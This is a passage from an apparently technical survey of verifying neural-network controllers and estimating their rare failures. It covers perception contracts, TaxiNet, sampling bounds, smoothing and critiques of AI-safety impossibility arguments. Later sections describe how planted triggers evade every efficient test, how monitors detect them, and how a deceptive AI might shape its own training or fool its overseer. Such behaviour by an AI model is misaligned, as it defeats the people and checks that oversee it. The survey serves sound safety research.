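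They did have to replace the benchmark's distance-estimating network, which has attention layers, with a simpler one. The simpler network is off by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 for the original. With ten GPU-hours per network, they proved 120 cells safe using the simpler network and only 10 using the original. They trained and tested the image model on simulator pictures, and they say no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces.

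*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) requires only that the controller give nearly the same command for an image model's generated image as for the real one. The model may get the colour of the sky wrong, for example, if that never affects the braking. This is a more sensible target than matching every pixel, but it still requires comparing the commands on real images, and repeating the comparison for each new controller.

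### Assuming a limit on the perception error

Many camera-based controllers first estimate a few quantities from the image and then apply a simple rule to them. A verifier can leave the images out of the proof by assuming that the estimation errors stay within some limit and checking the rule for every error within that limit. In the steering example above, if the network always places the aircraft two metres too far to the left, the aircraft settles two metres to the right of the centre line, which is harmless on a runway whose edges are ten metres away. The verifier can also check errors that vary over time, and the size of the perception network does not affect the check.

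Researchers call such an assumption a perception contract. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies contracts to an aircraft that lands by camera (6 state variables) and a drone that flies through gates (12 state variables). The method identifies conditions under which the systems are safe, and can reveal dangerous ones such as a low sun. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Turnquist, 2025) lets the limit on perception error vary with the system's state, because errors are much larger in some states than in others. A single limit for all states would have to be as large as the worst state requires.

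These limits come from data. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) says that researchers check only empirically whether the real perception network satisfies its contract.

### TaxiNet

A strict limit may have to be very wide if the network sometimes makes large mistakes. The alternative is to count how often it makes each mistake. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, the perception network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 input values, compared with 128 in the earlier taxiing study.

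The researchers had 11,108 images with known positions and headings. They divided the positions into five ranges and the headings into three, and counted the network's answers. These are the counts for the heading:

| True heading | Network's answer: straight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The network chose the right range for 70 per cent of the headings and 62 per cent of the positions. The analysis replaces the camera and the network with a random draw that has these frequencies. A standard program then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees. For 30 steps this took less than a tenth of a second, because the computation depends on the number of ranges, not the size of TaxiNet.

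The result is a probability of failure, and it is correct only if the images are representative and conditions stay the same. The model also draws the error at each step independently of earlier errors. When the aircraft is slightly right of the centre line, TaxiNet places it on the line 34 per cent of the time. Under the independence assumption, ten of these errors in a row have a probability of about 1 in 50,000. But if a shadow on the taxiway causes the first error, it may well cause the next nine. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly corrects this by using separate counts for bright and dark images, so the lighting no longer changes at random from step to step.

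Another problem is that the model treats mistakes that never occurred in the data as impossible. TaxiNet didn't place the aircraft on the right in any of the 398 images taken from far left, but a mistake that happens once in a thousand images would be absent from a sample of that size about two times in three.

### Testing and monitoring the assumption

Each of these results applies to the real world only if its assumption about images or perception errors is true. *Scalable Surrogate Verification* concedes that safety with generated images doesn't guarantee safety with real ones. Defenders can reply that every proof about a physical system depends on a model, which engineers can test beforehand and monitor in use. This is a good reply for brakes, where a few measurements on a wet road give the stopping distance, but it is less convincing for cameras.

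A limit on the perception error is easier to test than an image generator, because it concerns a few numbers that other instruments can measure. But a test in one environment may not apply in another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, calculate how confident one can be that an error model still holds in a new environment. In a simulated navigation task without images, the calculated confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four unchanged environments and 0 in ten changed ones.

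The separation is clean, but the system succeeded at most 51 per cent of the time in the ten changed environments, so counting failures would also have revealed the changes. The researchers excluded smaller changes because they couldn't say whether the model still held, but small changes are the ones that matter for a controller that may fail only very rarely. The reported confidence is also the median over all states, so it can be high even if the model is wrong for almost half of them.

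A more basic difficulty with monitoring is that a monitor can't compare the network's estimate with the true value, because a system that had the true value wouldn't need the estimate. It has to rely on indirect signs of error. For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues derived rules, based on the values in the network's last layers, that indicate a likely mistake. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after several failures in a row. About 82 per cent of the images passed. Accuracy on those was 76 per cent for the heading and 66 per cent for the position, up from 70 and 62 per cent without the check. The check lowers the calculated risk, but about a quarter of the heading estimates that pass it are still wrong.

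A stronger monitor requires no assumptions about the images. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, allowed the network to produce any output and computed which sequences of outputs could steer the aircraft off the taxiway. The monitor aborts before such a sequence is complete. For example, an aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead is safe as long as every output leads to the command "go straight", whether or not the outputs are correct. For a network with 303 possible outputs, the monitor has only 301 states.

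This guarantee holds in any light or weather that doesn't affect how the aircraft moves, because the monitor can infer the position from the known starting point and the commands given so far. The aircraft must therefore move exactly as the model predicts, and a gust of wind could break the guarantee. The probability that the monitor stops the aircraft also approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly if the network is more accurate. Stopping is usually acceptable on a taxiway.

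A car can't infer where a pedestrian is from its own commands. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* suggests working out all the states that an observation allows and acting as if the riskiest were true, for example by braking as if the pedestrian were at the shortest possible distance. This helps if the network detects the pedestrian but misjudges the distance. If the network may have missed the pedestrian, the riskiest state always has someone just ahead, and the car can never drive. Ruling out that state requires a second sensor, such as radar or lidar, and a limit on how often that sensor misses a person.

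## Estimating the chance of failure, and failures that sampling misses

The TaxiNet analysis calculated how likely a failure is, not whether one is possible. An engineer who accepts a small failure probability can replace the set X with a distribution D over inputs, such as the images a fleet of cars records in a year. The failure probability is the chance that an input drawn from D makes the controller violate its specification.

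Estimating the chance of failure only requires running the controller on inputs drawn from D and recognising the failures. More weights or sensor values make each run slower but don't increase the number of runs needed. The method works for any kind of network and doesn't require inequalities that describe every image of a pedestrian. The tests can use the hardware that will be in the car, so they include its rounding errors.

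### How many clean tests a small probability needs

Suppose that the controller fails with probability q on each test and that the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. This equals 5 per cent when qn = ln 20, or about 3. After n clean tests, one can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that

**q ≤ 3/n.**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95 per cent confidence level means that if q were larger than 3/n, n tests would all pass less than 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that q is at most 3/n. For 99.9 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9.

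On the stretched X, the toy braking controller fails for 1/240 of the readings. A hundred clean tests would show only that q is probably below 3 per cent, and it would take about 720 to show that q is probably below 1/240.

Checking for a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion tests. Even that rate may be too high if each decision counts as a test. A controller that acts 20 times a second makes 72,000 decisions an hour, so a million cars that each drive an hour a day make 72 billion decisions a day. If one decision in a billion fails, that is 72 failures a day.

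The tests also have to be independent, so 20 camera frames from the same second are closer to one test than to 20. A single failure raises the 95 per cent limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the engineer then retrains the network to fix the failure, the test count restarts from zero, because the earlier tests were of a different network.

### When the inputs come from somewhere else

The bound holds only for D. If the real inputs follow another distribution, in which no input is more than K times as likely as under D, the failure probability is at most K times as high. Three million tests without a failure give a bound of one in a million under D, so if K is 1,000, the bound for the new distribution is one in a thousand. If D contains no snow and the car drives in snow, no value of K is large enough.

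An adversary can choose inputs deliberately instead of sampling from D. For the small unsafe network built from eight logical conditions, a random tester needs about 27,000 attempts on average to find an unsafe input, but someone who knows the formula can try (0, 0, 0) first.

### Reaching rare failures with fewer tests

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution G, under which failures are more common. To correct for the change, it counts each failing input x as D(x)/G(x) instead of 1, where D(x) and G(x) are the probabilities of x under the two distributions. The average over all samples estimates the failure probability under D.

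The unsafe readings of the toy controller all lie in the corner where d is between 10 and 12 and v is between 10 and 11. This corner makes up 1/120 of X, so an engineer who samples only there weights each failure by 1/120. Half of the samples fail, so the estimate is ½ × 1/120 = 1/240, which is correct. A hundred samples give a typical error of about 10 per cent, whereas ordinary sampling needs about 24,000 for the same accuracy. But an engineer who sampled from a different corner would find no failures and estimate zero.

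Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. If the toy controller's readings are spread evenly over the stretched X, 3/20 of them give a command below 10. Of those, 1/4 give a command below 7, and of those, 1/9 give a command below 5, which is unsafe. The probability of an unsafe command is therefore 3/20 × 1/4 × 1/9 = 1/240. In a real application, the program keeps the samples that reach one level, copies them, moves the copies randomly within that level, and counts how many reach the next. A probability of one in a billion needs nine levels of one in ten, so a few thousand samples at each level may be enough.

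Webb and colleagues applied splitting to image classifiers in 2019 (Parulekar and Liu, 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*). Splitting works best when the output gets gradually worse as the input approaches a failure. A network with a hidden trigger may behave perfectly until the whole trigger is present, so splitting would have no intermediate levels to follow towards the failure.

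### Exact probabilities are harder still

Estimating a failure probability to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 samples, whatever the network. But estimating a tiny probability to within a factor of two is, in the worst case, at least as hard as finding an unsafe input. For example, a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables can be translated into a network whose unsafe inputs are the formula's solutions. If each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the failure probability is 2^−100 when the formula has exactly one solution and 0 when it has none. A method that was always right to within a factor of two would distinguish these cases.

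Computing the exact probability of failure means counting the unsafe inputs. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of counting problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula is #P-complete. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since a solution exists exactly when the count is above zero. A theorem of Seinosuke Toda implies that a polynomial-time method for #P-complete problems would also solve every problem in Σ₂P in polynomial time, including detecting hidden triggers.

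*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete. The proof uses the translation from 3-SAT by Katz and colleagues and allows only the inputs 0 and 1, so each solution of the formula corresponds to one unsafe input. Bournez and colleagues proved in October 2026 that counting is #P-complete even for networks of width 3 with one input, if the input must be a valid base-4 code. Their network outputs the number of conditions that a code leaves unsatisfied, so counting the codes that give zero counts the formula's solutions. Deciding whether more than half of the codes give zero is complete for the class PP, which contains NP. It is an open question whether these two results hold when the input can be any number between 0 and 1.

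Counting unsafe inputs can be hard even for a linear controller. Suppose every input is 0 or 1, no weight is negative, and the output is unsafe if the weighted sum is at most some limit. Setting every input to 0 gives the smallest sum, so one run shows whether an unsafe input exists. But counting the unsafe inputs is the counting version of the knapsack problem, which is #P-complete.

### Experiments with rare outputs

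In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested several ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers, and eight kinds of random input text, such as hexadecimal strings and random English words. A "failure" meant that the network chose a particular word or word fragment as the most likely continuation. Wu and Hilton ran each network 2^32 times on each kind of text to measure the true probabilities, and selected 256 outputs with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the network, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these outputs even once.

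Two of the methods used importance sampling. One adjusted the probability of each word separately. The other started with an existing text and changed one word at a time, favouring changes that made the target output more likely. A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), split the numbers entering the network's last layer into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part as if they were independent. This turned 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones without searching for inputs.

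Both importance-sampling methods were more accurate than QLD, and all three were better than ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton point out that finding a failing input can be infeasible even when the probability of failure is easy to estimate. For example, if a network computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function with 256-bit outputs, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Treating the outputs as random still gives a good estimate of that output's probability, 2^−256.

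The methods' raw estimates in the comparison were often zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real user wouldn't have. When Parulekar and Liu repeated the tests without this adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while QLD tended to overestimate, especially for those outputs.

Parulekar and Liu also tried multilevel splitting on the numbers inside the network instead of on the text. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did best for the one-layer and four-layer networks and roughly tied with QLD for the two-layer network. QLD did better than splitting when they penalised underestimates much more heavily. An underestimate is usually the more dangerous error in a safety assessment, but QLD's past overestimates don't guarantee that it will overestimate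 next time. Unlike the rule of three, these methods don't give an upper limit with a stated confidence.

### Estimating without running the network

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes how the organisation turned in 2025 to the more specific goal of estimating networks' behaviour more efficiently than random sampling can. The idea is to calculate probabilities from the weights. For example, if z follows the standard bell curve, the average of max(0, z) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. This formula gives the average without any sampling, whereas sampling needs about 340,000 values of z to estimate it with a typical error of 0.001.

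In a network, the numbers in later layers no longer follow a bell curve exactly. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate quantities called cumulants from layer to layer. The lowest cumulants give the units' averages and how pairs of units vary together, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. They prove that, for sufficiently wide networks with fixed depth and random weights, sampling takes longer than their method to reach the same accuracy, by a factor proportional to the width. Their proofs cover polynomial activations, but they also tested ReLU networks. With 256 units in each of four hidden layers, their best methods sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did.

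The gain was larger for rare events. In one test, the method estimated the probability that the weighted sum entering a unit in the last hidden layer exceeded 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it had a typical error below 30 per cent for events with a probability of about two in a million. It still beat every other method in the test for events almost a hundred times rarer.

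These networks had random weights, and the accuracy is an average over many of them, not a guarantee for each one. Depth also made the problem harder, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed calculation did worse than sampling at this width. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular higher-order departures from the bell curve important, but the current method doesn't track them. ARC hopes to identify them using information from the training process. Wu and colleagues expect that networks chosen by an adversary would also require information about how the adversary chose them, which an adversary who had planted a hidden trigger would have no reason to provide.

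### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can also support a guarantee about every input near a given one, if the controller itself uses random noise. To make a decision at input x, a smoothed controller adds independent bell-curve noise of typical size σ to every sensor value. It does this many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the majority answer. Let p be the probability that the network gives the acceptable answer, such as "brake", on a noisy copy of x. If p is above ½, the majority answer stays acceptable for every input whose straight-line distance from x is less than

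**R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).**

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

Moving the input a distance r from x moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. In the worst case, the 1 per cent of the old cloud that gave unacceptable answers lies in the direction of the move, beyond a flat boundary 2.33σ from x. The boundary is then 2.33σ − r from the centre of the new cloud, so the probability of an acceptable answer is at least Φ(2.33 − r/σ), which is above one half as long as r is less than 2.33σ. This argument does not depend on the network's structure, so it applies to a network of any size.

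The engineer has to estimate p by sampling, and the rule of three limits how high a value of p the samples can support. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the acceptable answer, p is at least 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence. For σ = 0.5, this makes R about 1.37. Using 100,000 copies raises R only to about 2.0, and using 10 million raises it to about 2.5.

These distances are small for images. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a distance of 1.16 in an 84 by 84 pixel image is enough to turn one black pixel white, or to change all 7,056 pixels by about 3.5 grey levels each. In an image with 150,528 values, like those in the VGG16 benchmark, the same distance allows a change of less than one level in every value. The noise has a typical size of half the brightness range, so an engineer would normally have to train the network on noisy images. Less noise would distort the images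 less, but R would shrink in proportion to σ for the same p.

The guarantee applies to the noise-averaged version of the network around one input. The original network may still give the wrong answer at x, so the car has to use the majority vote for every decision. With 1,000 noisy copies and 20 decisions a second, that takes 20,000 runs of the network every second. Each new camera image also needs its own guarantee.

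### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that some hidden triggers escape every efficient test, not only random sampling. Their theorems assume, as much of cryptography does, that certain problems are hard to solve. They cover two situations:

- If the tester can only run the network, any classifier can have a version with a hidden trigger such that no efficient tester finds even one input on which the two versions differ.
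- If the tester also sees the weights and the training data, the result holds for particular training methods, including one for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. No efficient test can distinguish a network with a planted trigger from an honestly trained one.

In both cases, someone with a secret key can change the network's answer by slightly altering an input. The triggered inputs are too rare for someone without the key to find by testing on ordinary data.

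This also limits verifiers. Suppose some training method always produced robust networks, and an attacker could plant undetectable triggers in them. A sound verifier would never certify a network with a trigger as robust. If it were also efficient and regularly certified networks without triggers, it could be used to detect triggers, contradicting the theorem. An efficient, sound verifier would therefore have to return "don't know" for almost all the networks without triggers, even though they were robust. An honest trainer who could prove a network robust could avoid this problem by supplying the proof with the network, because no valid proof exists for a network with a trigger.

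The theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues concerns the average case, whereas NP-completeness concerns only the worst case. Almost all networks that the attacker's procedure randomly generates are indistinguishable from honest ones. But the theorem covers only deliberately planted triggers, and it gives no evidence that ordinary training produces such triggers by accident. Its assumptions are also stronger than P ≠ NP, since they imply it but nobody knows how to derive them from it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* notes that neither this theorem nor its own worst-case result on detecting triggers implies the other.

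*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and describes triggers that no algorithm can detect from the weights, however much computation it uses. This is possible only if honestly trained networks almost always have the same weakness, so the attacker's only advantage is knowing how to exploit it.

A defender may be able to disable a trigger without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse using random noise to do this, as in smoothing. It works if the defender knows roughly how much a triggered input differs from the original. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plant a trigger that survives it, and the noise needed to stop such a trigger may ruin the network's answers on ordinary inputs. A runtime filter based on an invariant avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on noise.

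### Recognising a trigger when it appears

A monitor has an easier task than a tester, because it sees the triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary yes-or-no function from some class, such as all networks of a given size.
2. Chance selects one input from the distribution as the trigger.
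3. The attacker replaces the function with another from the same class, which gives a different answer on the trigger but differs on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If attackers could choose it before choosing the original function, they could start with a function that already gave an odd answer on the trigger and "alter" it by removing the oddity. The defender could not then tell which function was the original.

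The defence predicts the answer on the suspicious input from the function's answers on other, randomly drawn inputs. It repeats this with several small samples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the actual answer. Small samples are unlikely to include any other inputs where the attacker changed the function.

The class's VC dimension limits how well any defence can work. It is the largest number of inputs to which the class's functions can give every combination of yes and no answers. For rules of the form "brake if the distance is below some limit", the VC dimension is 1, because such a rule can give either answer at any one distance but can't brake at the longer of two distances and not at the shorter. Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computation, the best defence errs with probability roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to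 a maximum of one half, which is the error probability of guessing.

If the VC dimension is a million, the defence can therefore work against triggers that affect far fewer than one input in a million. Sampling can find more common triggers if the tester recognises a wrong answer.

The result is less favourable when computation is limited. An efficient defence exists for every class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. For decision trees, when all inputs are equally likely, there is a defence that takes no longer than evaluating a single tree. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all logic circuits of polynomial size. The same is true for ReLU networks, because they can imitate such circuits.

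Attackers with less control over training can't hide their triggers as well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence the network only through the labels of its training examples. For the trigger to work, the network must learn from those examples to recognise triggered inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure to obtain a detector. If the rule for what counts as a trigger is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the network can't learn it either.

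In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defence succeeded or failed together. Both the network and the defender learned the rule as the number of examples grew when the secret was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when it was a fully random key. The result doesn't cover attackers who change the weights directly or control the random choices made during training. The defender also needs examples of triggered inputs, and random testing is unlikely to find any.

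## The intractability argument applied to advanced AI

Some people conclude from the hardness results that nobody will ever be able to guarantee the safety of advanced AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An advanced AI system may receive any of an exponentially large number of inputs.
2. A single failure could be catastrophic, so a guarantee must cover all of them.
3. Deciding whether a network fails on any input in a set is NP-hard, and for systems that act repeatedly it can be worse.
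4. If P and NP differ, no fast method can decide this for every network.
5. So nobody can guarantee that an advanced AI system is safe.

The argument doesn't show that verifying advanced AI is intractable, because a method that fails on some networks may still work on the ones that developers build. A large number of possible inputs doesn't show that those networks are hard to verify either, since a linear controller can have just as many and is easy to verify.

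### Where the argument comes from

Paul Christiano described the difficulty in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). The post defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we would not accept it even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. It assumes that, during training, a judge can decide whether any given record of observations and actions is catastrophic. Training could then search all possible environments for one in which the system causes a catastrophe, penalise the system, and repeat until the search finds nothing. Christiano calls the exponential search the big problem with this method. An episode with 100 yes-or-no observations allows about 10^30 different sequences of observations.

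Christiano did not conclude that guarantees are impossible. He suggested training a second AI system to look for environments in which the first one fails, but warned that this probably won't be enough on its own. He also assumed that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter objected that no such policy exists if the judge looks only at outcomes, because even a stopped car can be hit from behind. The judge has to assess the system's decisions, which makes the specification harder to write.

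In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger repeats Christiano's example of a network that behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody knew these factors when Hubinger wrote, so no search for bad inputs could be expected to produce one. But somebody may publish the factors one day, and the network can check them with a single multiplication.

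The example is a bigger problem for testing than for verification. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048 is not prime, so anyone who understood what the network was checking could prove that an unsafe input exists without finding it. *Low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of informal notes, similarly argues that we can object to an AI that would kill everyone if it received a solution to a 3-SAT formula, even if we can't solve the formula.

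Hubinger also gives a reason for wanting more than a good test record. Suppose a network behaves well in n training steps, deployment steps come from the same distribution, and every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start. The chance of at least one failure in m deployment steps is then m/(n + m + 1), which is about one half when n and m are both a million.

### *The Alignment Trap*

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives a formal version of the whole argument and cites a survey of impossibility results in AI by Brcic and Yampolskiy. Yao argues that as AI becomes more capable, its failures could do more harm, so society will tolerate only a lower error rate. But checking whether the error rate is below a limit ε is coNP-complete. Yao proves this by taking a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and building a system that fails exactly when the formula is false. If the system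 fails for just one of the 2^m possible assignments of values to the variables, its error rate is 2^−m, so the proof works for any ε below that.

Yao claims that a tolerance of one in a billion is in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. The theorem doesn't support this, because its threshold of 2^−m falls as the number of input bits, m, grows. With 100 input bits, the threshold is about 10^−30, far below one in a billion. The proof covers a tolerance of one in a billion only for systems with at most 29 input bits, and a computer can try every input of such a system, since there are at most 537 million. For larger systems, an exact verdict is hard for a different reason, because it requires counting failures. But by the rule of three, about three billion tests without a failure are enough to support a limit of one in a billion.

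Yao also argues that safe systems are extremely rare. In one theorem, the share of perfectly safe policies is at most 2^(−2^m), where m is the number of input bits. For m = 10, that is about 10^−308. The proof counts all functions that turn m bits into a yes or a no, and assumes that only one is safe.

Most specifications leave more freedom than that. A controller with ten input bits has 1,024 possible inputs. If it must brake for eight of them and may do anything for the others, one in 256 possible functions is safe.

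A function may be easy to build even if it is the only correct one. For example, of the roughly 2^(6 × 10^20) functions that map two 32-bit numbers to a third, exactly one adds them correctly, and ordinary processors compute it all the time. Engineers design such circuits rather than picking them at random, and training similarly favours networks that do well on its examples. Whether those networks are also safe on other inputs is a serious question, but we can't settle it by counting functions.

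Yao's experiment does not fit the rarity claim well. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability of at most 1 per cent. A random draw of a thousand such linear policies would therefore have about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one that safe, without any training.

According to another theorem, robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero, so random weights would have no chance of producing one. The proof includes the claim that there are unsafe networks arbitrarily close to every safe one. This is false for a network with a safety margin. The toy braking controller, with distances up to 10, has such a margin if the required command is at least 4 instead of 5. If each of its six weights then changes by up to 1 per cent and each of its three added constants by up to 0.1, the command still never falls below 4.4, even for readings up to 0.1 outside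 X. The resulting networks are all safe, and they form a nine-dimensional box with nonzero volume.

Yao also claims that, for any list of alignment techniques, some policy defeats them all. One counterexample is a technique that replaces every policy with one that always takes a safe default action, which is useless but which no policy defeats. The braking filter is a more useful counterexample, because it keeps the car inside its invariant whatever the network does.

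Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that capable systems are optimisers that seek out edge cases, so good average behaviour gives little assurance. This is a good reason to cover every input instead of only typical ones. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks to verify, and an opponent who can choose any input doesn't make a given network harder to verify. The defence is stronger if the opponent also controls the weights. Someone who plants an undetectable trigger chooses a network because it is hard to check, and a deceptive AI that could influence its own training might do the same.

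### *No Certificate for Alignment*

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verification procedure can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one certifies every aligned system, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time.

Part of the proof applies known results. For ReLU networks, a procedure that is both sound and complete can't run in polynomial time unless P = NP. For systems that can imitate any computer program, no such procedure exists, however slow. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953). If some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no method can decide for every program whether it has the property. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have a fixed context window and finite precision, so NP-hardness is the relevant result for them.

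Agarwal also gives an argument meant to hold even if P = NP. A tractable procedure can run the system on only polynomially many inputs. Some misaligned system gives the same answers as an aligned one on all of those inputs, so the procedure must either certify both or reject both.

That is true of testing, but a verifier can also read the weights. In Agarwal's own example, a classifier with a single parameter θ outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 for the rest, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a tester could easily miss the difference, while a verifier only has to compare θ with 0.05. And if P equaled NP, a polynomial-time verifier would exist for all ReLU networks with linear specifications, contrary to this argument's conclusion.

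Agarwal tested the claim on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden ReLU units, trained to keep its output at 0.5 or higher on a square. Interval bounds proved this for smaller squares with up to 49 per cent of the area, but not for the whole square. Agarwal treats this failure as confirmation of the claim, but the bounds were too loose, and better methods have existed for years. The 32 units switch on or off along 32 lines, which divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, so a complete verifier could check the whole square with at most 529 small linear programs.

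If P and NP differ, the three-way conflict is still real, because NP-completeness alone implies it. Every sound polynomial-time verifier then fails to certify some safe ReLU network, though the theorem doesn't show which. In any case, Agarwal sensibly advises that a safety claim should state which inputs it covers and which of the three properties it gives up.

### Building systems that people can check

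Developers don't have to verify an arbitrary network, because they can choose an architecture and training method that make verification easier and discard any network for which the verifier can't reach an answer. For example, training on the verifier's bounds made the lidar-guided quadrotor much faster to verify. But such successes involve either a few state variables or small changes to one picture, and the methods often reduce accuracy. These results don't show that developers could do the same for a highly capable system.

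Ordinary software is a useful precedent because people have verified particular programs, even though Rice's theorem applies to programs in general. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of seL4, a fully verified microkernel (the core of an operating system). It also mentions HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, which showed that formal methods could feasibly eliminate all exploitable bugs. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes machine-checked proofs of security properties for Morello, a prototype processor architecture from Arm with built-in memory protection. These proofs are not limited, as testing is, to a tiny fraction of the paths a program might take.

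The precedent shows that "no method works for every system" doesn't imply "no method works for this one". But it is less encouraging for trained networks than for ordinary software. Programmers usually have a reason to believe that their code works, such as a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats, and a proof can build on that reason. Nobody writes the weights of a trained network, and training doesn't produce an explanation of why they work. A short proof may exist, but there's no particular reason to expect one.

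### Searching over descriptions instead of inputs

Relaxed adversarial training, which Hubinger develops from a proposal by Christiano, makes the search for failures easier. An adversary only has to write a description, called a pseudo-input, of an input on which the network would behave unacceptably. For example, the adversary can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors.

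Christiano set two requirements for the permitted descriptions. The network must be able to behave acceptably under all of them fairly easily, and if it would behave badly under one, the adversary must be able to find that description easily. The first requirement rules out "inputs that would make the network want to kill everyone", because no network could behave acceptably under that description. Hubinger prefers to allow almost any description and weight it by how likely it is to apply. For example, if there is a 1 per cent chance that the network ever sees the factors, and a 90 per cent chance that it would then do harm, the penalty is 0.9 per cent.

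Verifiers already do something similar with numbers when they use a relaxation, which covers many inputs at once. Certified training penalises the network for failures anywhere in the relaxation, including failures that no real input would cause. This lowers accuracy on images, which suggests that even there, the requirement to keep good behaviour easy is hard to meet.

When an input is only described in words, people can't calculate how the network would respond, and they can't produce the input to find out. Hubinger proposes that a stronger version of the same network judge the likely response, with humans involved at least at first and with tools for inspecting the network's internals. But if the network is deceptive, its overseer may be deceptive too. Hubinger suggests using an older version that people still trust, and lists conditions under which the scheme would work. The scheme might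 well find failures that no search over inputs could reach. But it produces a trained judge's estimate, not the kind of guarantee that is impossible according to the intractability argument.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a different approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It requires a formal safety specification and a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A verifier then produces a proof that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification.

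*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* largely agrees with critics that the weights of large AI models are intractable to reason about, but explains that the guarantees don't concern those weights. Instead, the verifier checks the AI's outputs before they take effect, like the braking filter on a larger scale. If the verifier can't determine whether a proposed action is safe, the system doesn't carry it out, so intractability makes the system less useful but not more dangerous.

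The guarantee may also cover only a limited period, after which the system shuts down unless the verifier approves it again. In one version of the Simplex architecture, the verifier checks only that the backup controller could still recover after the next couple of steps.

Most of the criticism is about the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the real world closely enough. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) compares the proposal with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out bugs in the lander's software, but about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about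 50 to 40 per cent.

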